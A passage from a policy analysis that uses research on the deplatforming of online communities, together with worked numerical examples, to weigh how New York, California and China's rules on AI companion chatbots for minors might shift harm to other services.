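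On the standalone sites, members of The_Donald whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could trace by username became about 32% more likely to write a toxic post. They also used "we" and "they" more often, which can be a sign that a group is uniting against outsiders. Incels members showed no significant change in toxicity, so the group that remains after a ban is often, but not always, more extreme.

The average member of the new sites posted far more than the average member had on Reddit because people who rarely posted did not move, not because the bans made members more active. The traced members had already been much more active than most. In The_Donald, they averaged 127 posts each in the four months before the move, compared with 37 for all members. After moving, they typically posted about 40% less. Some of the drop among the most active members would have happened anyway, since people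 who have an unusually busy four months tend to be less busy in the next four.

The new platform's rules also affect how people behave there. When Parler tightened its moderation, its existing users' posts became less toxic, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023). Some users may have moved to platforms with looser rules, so the improvement on Parler could overstate the overall improvement.

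### Why most of the audience stayed behind

People post on a forum because others will read and reply, so each person who stays behind when it moves makes the new site less attractive to everyone else. Reddit also brings in readers without any effort by a forum's members. Someone who came to read about football can stumble on a political forum there, but has to know about a standalone site to visit it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as the platform's power of distribution, and it would explain why the number of newcomers fell so sharply.

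People also tend to stay on, or return to, an old platform they can still use. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) examines academics who tried to leave Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Many went to a rival, Mastodon, and came back because it was not a good enough substitute, according to *Reddit Rehab* (2025). Others waited to move to Bluesky, another rival, until the people they knew were there, according to *Reflecting on 1,000 Social Media Journeys* (Solomonik, Ruiz and Heuer, 2026).

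*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied Gettr, a network that attracted many right-wing users. It compared Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups differed only in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed. The paper suggests that the users who still had accounts may have valued being able to argue with opponents on Twitter.

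When a group with strong ties is banned, part of its audience can follow it to another platform. Monti and colleagues counted two people as connected if they had commented on the same post. Among the members they could trace, 16.7% of GreatAwakening's old connections reappeared on Voat, significantly more than expected by chance. The figure for FatPeopleHate was 9.4%, no better than chance.

### Whether a smaller, angrier group does less harm

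Thomas and Wahedi are optimistic about removals because removing a hate group's leaders or pages cuts it off from the people on its edge, whom it most needs to recruit. Cima and colleagues are more cautious about Reddit's Great Ban, because the most toxic users may have taken their behaviour to other sites, where it could get worse and affect the people already there.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it would be good or bad if a community posted half as much but each member became 10% more toxic. If harm depends on the number of toxic posts, it would fall by 45%, because 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Their figures for The_Donald give a less clear answer. If the whole community became 32% more toxic, as the traced members did, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 40% just after the move, when posting was down 55%. Over the full four months, with posting down only 10%, it would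 have risen by about 19%.

The estimates for Voat differ just as much between communities. If everyone who joined had written as many messages there as the average member had on Reddit, FatPeopleHate would have produced about a quarter as many toxic messages as before, and GreatAwakening about the same number.

The number of toxic posts may also be the wrong measure of harm. If hateful material does harm mainly by upsetting or persuading the people who see it, a smaller audience is a large gain, even if the remaining members write more of it. But if the harm comes mainly from a few people who go on to harass or attack someone, losing thousands of casual readers may achieve little, and a more extreme core could make matters worse. Vu and colleagues had no reliable data on offline harassment, so they could not tell whether the campaign against Kiwi Farms protected the forum's victims. None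 of the other studies measured such harm either.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that because a ban slows a community's growth, a platform that acts sooner leaves fewer people to form a new site.

### What carries over to companions

An AI companion needs no audience, so the large losses of members in the Reddit studies probably overstate how many companion users would stop. Parler's shutdown is a better guide to what happens when a whole service closes and its rivals stay open. On phones, visits to other platforms rose by about 90% as much as visits to Parler fell. If a companion shutdown moved 90% of use to other services and ended the rest, with no other harms, it would increase total harm if those services were more than about 1.1 times as harmful as the one that closed.

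Removing companions from a general assistant is more like closing one subreddit. People who lost a character in Doubao or a favourite model in ChatGPT could still use the rest of the assistant, just as most FatPeopleHate members still had other reasons to use Reddit. Casual users may well stay and lose interest in companionship. Those who see a companion as their partner are more like GreatAwakening's members, many of whom left Reddit completely to recover what they had lost.

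Banning a companion platform is less likely to leave behind an angrier group of users, because a person talking to a chatbot has no crowd to egg them on. Companion use also mainly affects the user, whereas hate forums harm people who never visit them. However, Parler's experience with stricter rules suggests that safeguards on the platforms users move to can change what happens there.

The fall in newcomers is the effect most likely to carry over to bans on companion apps, because many people find them in app stores and on social media, much as Reddit users found The_Donald while reading something else. Removing influencers from social media also reduces the attention they receive online overall, according to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024).

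The number of people joining The_Donald fell by about 36% when it moved from Reddit to its own website. If a ban on AI companions reduced the number of new users by the same share, it would reduce harm among would-be users as long as the alternatives were less than about 1.6 times as harmful. The number of people joining Incels fell by 96%, but some of those who would have joined probably went to Braincels, another subreddit on the same theme that reportedly grew after Reddit banned Incels.

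The number of newcomers should fall less when one company acts alone than when a national rule or an app store's policy removes most of the popular apps at once, leaving only services that people have to seek out. Even then, publicity about the ban could prompt curious people to look for those services, as it did with Kiwi Farms.

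## How the design of a restriction changes its effect

A law meant to protect teenagers might reduce total harm by keeping most of them on a supervised service, while another with the same aim might increase it by sending them to unsupervised ones. Each design choice changes a different term in the formula for a restriction's net effect, and New York, California and China have chosen differently on almost every point.

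### What the three sets of rules require

New York's law (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Five concern dangerous or deceptive behavior by a chatbot: promoting suicide, self-harm or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy; producing sexual material; putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails; and misleading minors about being a machine.

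The other seven concern the relationship itself. A chatbot may not:

- present itself as a human or feeling character, real or fictional;
- state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- offer personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings;
- use personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago;
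- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general prohibits by regulation.

The earlier of California's two laws, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires operators to keep a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to say that the chatbot is an AI where people might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. An operator that never asks a user's age can avoid this duty.

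The newer law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law also deletes the duties SB 243 gives operators towards users they know are minors. This deletion has no delayed start date, so it probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. Minors would then have neither set of protections for six months, although the suicide protocol would still apply.

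China's measures cover adults too, with extra protection for minors and elderly people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use. The table compares the main provisions. Its information on Chinese fines comes from IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

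| | New York | California (SB 1119) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protection | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Minors, or everyone if the operator skips age checks | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors |
| Relationships | No output may state or imply a personal relationship | No romantic interest, claims of a special bond, or encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, and no inducing dependence at any age |
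| Memory | Nothing personal from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago | Off until a parent turns it on, with looser rules at 16 and 17 | Users must have control over their personal data |
| Time | No limit | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | Reminders every two hours for users who seem dependent |
| Maximum fine | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 if harm results |

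### Removing features instead of access

When a company removes a feature, some people keep using the service, which adds the term g·k to the formula. Here k is the share of hours that stay on the altered service, and g is the harm of an hour there relative to an hour before the change. Total harm, as a fraction of the old harm, is then g·k + c + r·m + s·q + L.

In the earlier invented example, a ban raises total harm by 15% if the alternatives are twice as harmful and the loss harm is 0.05. Suppose that a feature limit instead makes the service half as harmful, and that of every 100 hours of use, 50 stay on the service, 10 continue through circumvention, 20 move to those alternatives and 20 stop. With the same loss harm, total harm falls by 20%. But if the altered chatbot is so dull that only 10 hours stay, 10 continue through circumvention, 45 move and 35 stop, total harm rises by 10%.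 In these invented cases, a feature limit does much better than a ban only if people are willing to use the altered service.

New York's law may leave little a companion user wants. Because it covers fictional characters, a 15-year-old could no longer improvise a story with a chatbot playing a human detective, the kind of creative play many of Character.AI's teenage users valued. The memory rule also prevents the chatbot from asking on Tuesday about a problem the user described on Monday.

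That rule could also make a chatbot less safe. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information in a new conversation the next day, because the rule has no exception for safety. California's law does have one, since its definition of memory excludes information that the operator needs to keep the child safe.

Feature limits can cause the same distress as a ban if they remove what made the relationship possible. Replika's users grieved in February 2023 even though the service stayed open. In Do and colleagues' analysis of 19 disruptions, the effect on users depended on whether the change cut off the relationship, not on whether the service closed. New York's seven relationship rules would probably cut it off for an attached teenager, so L could be about as high as under a ban. The five rules on danger and deceit should cause much less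 distress, because few people would grieve if a chatbot stopped encouraging secrecy.

Common Sense Media defends the relationship rules by arguing that the features they prohibit make companions dangerous. It helped develop the bill with the state attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the features "dangerous, and even deadly, for kids and teens" in a statement quoted in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). In the group's survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

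The strongest version of this case is about future users. A chatbot that claims to love a child, remembers everything and never disagrees can create the attachment that makes it hard to leave. A restriction would cause existing users a one-time loss, but it would keep every later group of teenagers from forming the attachment.

The survey also supports a narrower rule. If half of teenagers use companions regularly and severe harm is rare, most of the teenagers who lose access to role-play were not in danger. California's law, which targets romance, dependence and false claims of being human, would leave more room for ordinary fiction. New York could allow plainly fictional characters and keep nearly all of its protection against self-harm and sexual content.

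### When a feature rule becomes a ban

Operators can turn a rule about features into a ban by deciding that compliance isn't worth the cost. The Chinese measures let adults keep virtual partners, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed characters from their general assistants for everyone. Dedicated companion apps stayed open.

The work of monitoring users is a more likely reason for the decision than the fines, since 200,000 yuan is negligible for ByteDance. To keep a feature that earned little, the company would have had to look for minors, dependence and distress among the hundreds of millions of people using its general assistant. It also had a companion app to send people to. A legislator who wants adults to keep access therefore has to consider what each operator would gain by staying.

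California's law gives operators a similar reason to exclude children. Most of its duties, including crisis protocols, parental controls and independent audits, apply only to operators that admit minors. An operator that bars them mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so, which is much cheaper for a small company. The law could therefore lead more operators to bar minors, as Character.AI did, although its purpose is to make a safer version available to them.

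Opponents of New York's law expect the same result there. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo on an earlier draft, argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, including educational and general-purpose ones. The council is a business lobby with an interest in lighter regulation, but the final text partly supports its concern. It exempts research and technical-assistance tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, has no exemption for educational tools, and does not specify whether each offending message counts as a separate $25,000 violation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

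Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing an earlier California bill, AB 1064, in 2025. His veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but rejected what would in effect be a ban on the technology for minors. A year later he signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI's support suggests that a large assistant can operate under the rules. That matters for displaced teenagers because most large assistants do much better than companion apps in tests with suicidal users.

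### One company or the whole market

In *From Bans to Recalls* (Brookings Institution, 2026), law professor Gaia Bernstein argues that no company can make its AI companions less addictive alone, because it will lose users to competitors that keep theirs engaging. This is central to her argument for regulation. A rule that applied to every company would set a minimum standard.

Bernstein proposes treating AI companions like drugs. A company would have to show before launch that its chatbot keeps to guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Regulators could also order a recall of chatbots already on the market, which would require a company to withdraw an unsafe product until it fixed it. In her view, laws that people call bans, including New York's, are recalls, because operators may return with a safer design. She points out that most recalls of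 cars and medical devices are voluntary, since the threat of an order is usually enough.

Whether a market-wide rule lowers total harm depends on what it requires of rival services. If it makes them safer, their relative harm, r, falls, and people who move to them are harmed less even if nobody stops. If it closes them, fewer people move, but those who do have only non-compliant services left. For example, one company's age bar might move half of the hours to services 1.2 times as harmful, while a national ban might move a fifth of them to services three times as harmful. In both cases r·m, where m is the share of hours moved, is 0.6, so the national ban reduces harm no more than the age bar does, except among people who have not started.

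One weakness of Bernstein's framework is that repairing a chatbot can itself harm its users. She praises "over-the-air" recalls, in which carmakers fix vehicles by updating the software, as a model for chatbots. Drivers rarely mind such an update, but when Replika's users received one in 2023, some felt they had lost a spouse. Bernstein acknowledges that altered companions distress people and uses this as an argument against delay, since attachments will be deeper in a few years. That supports acting early to protect people who have not started using companions, but it does not reduce the loss for those already attached.

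The safety test is also weak because severe events are so rare that trials the size of the existing ones would probably miss them. Before launch, a regulator could test whether a companion manipulates users who try to say goodbye or responds badly to a simulated suicidal teenager, but it could not verify that users' friendships will remain intact for years. Companies would need to report harm after launch, which Bernstein also wants to make compulsory.

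### Minors or everyone

A ban for all ages removes the advantage of lying about one's age, so c is lower. It also takes companions away from adults, who suffer the loss even though trials found almost no average harm to them over a month. An age bar concentrates the benefit on children, and severe harms to children prompted most of these laws, but some children will still get into the adult service. A commentary republished in Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* complains that Chinese apps' modes for minors are often a formality because the apps don't insist on identity checks. It also reports that children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any human-like companion service that the rules still allow them.

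An age limit also affects adults, who have to prove they aren't children. Character.AI's American accounts include roughly 90 adults for every 10 minors. If a fifth of the adults on a service with that ratio refuse an age check, the rule restricts 18 adults for every 10 minors. Some of those adults will move to a service without age checks.

Civil-liberties groups object most strongly to the checks on users, which Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expects to involve driver's licences, passports and facial scans. Their objection is especially strong for companions, because people tell them things they would not tell a friend. An adult who fears that a leak could connect their name to those conversations has a good reason to avoid the check, even if they have done nothing illegal.

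New York's law addresses part of this objection. Operators must offer more than one method of checking age, including at least one that requires no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. A birth date that the user types in counts only if it indicates that they are a minor. These rules limit what an operator learns about a user's identity, but not the conversations it stores.

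California relies more on the device. The operator asks the phone's operating system or app store for the user's age group, so adults don't have to give a passport to every chatbot company. This is less intrusive, but it depends on the phone having accurate information. If an adult sets up a phone and later gives it to a child, the phone could still report the user as an adult.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, would let parents decide whether to restrict their children's access. Its most detailed proposal, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Adults would not have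 to prove their age.

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues more broadly that bans would cut young people off from support at any hour, practice at social skills and a safe place to explore their personality. It cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried companions, the same share that Common Sense Media reports, but emphasises that most saw them as tools, not friends. The evidence on benefits is weaker than ITIF suggests, since trials show temporary relief from loneliness that does not seem to build up. But trials in adults are consistent with its point that the average teenage user isn't in danger.

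The child flag would protect children whose parents use it, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot because nobody at home pays attention is probably less likely to have one on their phone. ITIF's funding is a reason to check its claims, though not to dismiss them, and its objection to age checks for all users overlaps with that of civil-liberties groups.

ITIF also objects that many bills cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies did not design as companions. People use them as companions anyway, so exempting them would miss most companion use. A better reason for caution is that r may be well below 1 if an age bar on companion apps pushes teenagers towards assistants that respond well in a crisis. A law that makes those assistants colder could reduce dependence among the people who stay, but it could also send those who want a relationship to a service that ignores the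 law.

### Notice, exports and existing users

Lawmakers can reduce the harm of losing a companion by requiring a gradual ending. New York's law takes effect 65 days after the governor signed it, which LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, calls a short turnaround for companies. China allowed 96 days, and California allows 294 for most of its duties towards children. These periods give operators time to prepare, but they help users only if operators tell them about the change. Neither New York's nor California's law requires operators to warn users that a companion will change or to offer any kind of farewell.

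A staged withdrawal mainly changes L. Character.AI's daily limit, announced weeks before the full ban, gave teenagers time to say goodbye and look for help, but it also gave rival developers time to recruit them. Notice is more useful if the operator also directs people to a safer service, or at least to a person who can help.

Letting users export their conversations involves a similar trade-off. A saved record can ease the loss, but it also makes it easier to rebuild the companion elsewhere. Suppose an export lowers L by 0.03 and leads 5 of every 100 hours to move instead of stopping. If the stopped hours would have been harmless, the export reduces total harm only when r is below 0.6. So an export helps if most of the extra movers go to a well-behaved assistant, but does harm if they go to an unmoderated site. People who would have moved anyway benefit from the export without this added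 harm.

California's SB 1119 requires operators to keep records of conversations about serious self-harm for three years in an exportable form, but this preserves evidence and doesn't help users cope with losing a companion. New York courts can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could leave users with less than they had before.

Another way to avoid loss harm is to close the service only to new users. In the earlier example with r = 2, this would keep the 20% fall in harm among future users and avoid the 10% rise among existing ones. For minors, the exemption for existing users would end within five years, when even a 13-year-old has turned 18.

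Letting existing users keep their companions has a drawback, because those users include the people in most danger. If a companion encourages a 14-year-old to hide their distress, letting them keep it is the worst option. A compromise could let existing users keep the character and its memory but immediately apply the rules on self-harm, sexual content and secrecy to everyone. New York and California do not distinguish between existing and new users. California does treat old and new products differently, requiring a risk assessment only before an operator releases a new chatbot or substantially changes an existing one.

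### App stores, payment firms and small services

Duties on operators work best against companies that have staff, money and a reputation to lose. New York's law covers anyone who provides a companion to a user in the state, wherever the provider is based, and it can make affiliated companies share liability if they structured themselves to avoid it. But only the attorney general can sue. A single $25,000 penalty equals about 21 years of income for Seewa AI, a one-man service in Paris that took in about $100 a month. Its developer would have a strong reason to stop serving New York users if the state could make him pay, but collecting the penalty in France would probably cost more than it was worth.

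California lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, sue, which adds enforcement without adding public staff. But suing a developer with no assets achieves little. The law also exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from independent audits until 2032. That probably exempts every dedicated companion app, since even Character.AI sold only about $2.5 million of advertising a month. The companies that must pay for audits will mostly be large ones whose chatbots already behave better in tests.

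Bernstein accepts that operators can move abroad but argues that regulators should act on distribution. Apple and Google supply most apps to Americans, so the law could make them remove companions that break the rules. Payment firms could also refuse to serve the operators of those companions, as American law already requires for unlawful online gambling. China's measures place duties on distribution platforms, according to Fang, Dong and Yuan (2026) in *AI Companionship Without Manipulation*.

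App-store duties should mainly raise f, the share of would-be users who never start, because newcomers often find companions while browsing a store. They should also lower m. But app stores and payment firms have little control over free browser-based services or local models.

Regulators cannot police every small service, but the evidence suggests they may not need to. If displaced companion users move to the largest services still open, as displaced viewers of adult sites did, action against the ten or twenty largest would cover most of the hours of use that shift. Bernstein similarly argues that regulation needs to change incentives for most companies, not achieve perfect compliance.

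A small number of people remain on the worst sites. They may include the teenagers in most danger, and fines are unlikely to reach every operator that wants their business. Crisis support and attentive adults probably matter more for these users than another rule on companies.

### Whether a supervised version would hold teenagers

California's SB 1119 comes closest to creating a supervised companion for minors. Memory and notifications are off by default, and only a linked parent account can change the settings. Parents can also block access for under-16s. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law grew out of an initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed and then halted to let the legislature take over. Two supporters, Children Now and Encode, wanted the bill to go further.

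ITIF also favours parental controls, but opposes time limits set by law. If a parent does nothing, the child keeps whatever the company offers under ITIF's approach, but gets two hours a day and no chatbot memory under California's. California's limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a determined teenager could spend two hours on each of three apps from different operators. Some Dutch gamblers seem to have got around deposit limits in a similar way.

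Bernstein doubts that parental consent works, arguing that minors routinely get around parental tools and that companies have little reason to enforce them. Supervised services have had mixed results. Character.AI says its early filters drove away many teenagers, while Norway's state casino won some players back from foreign sites but also attracted new ones. A version for teenagers may lose them if it is dull enough to be safe, but draw in new users if it is appealing enough to keep them.

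New York will restrict relationship features from January 2027, and California will allow a supervised version from July. If supervision keeps teenagers on compliant services, their hours on services that ignore the rules should rise less in California than in New York. Researchers could test this by tracking the devices of a panel of teenagers in both states and in states without such laws, provided that they recruit the panel before January.
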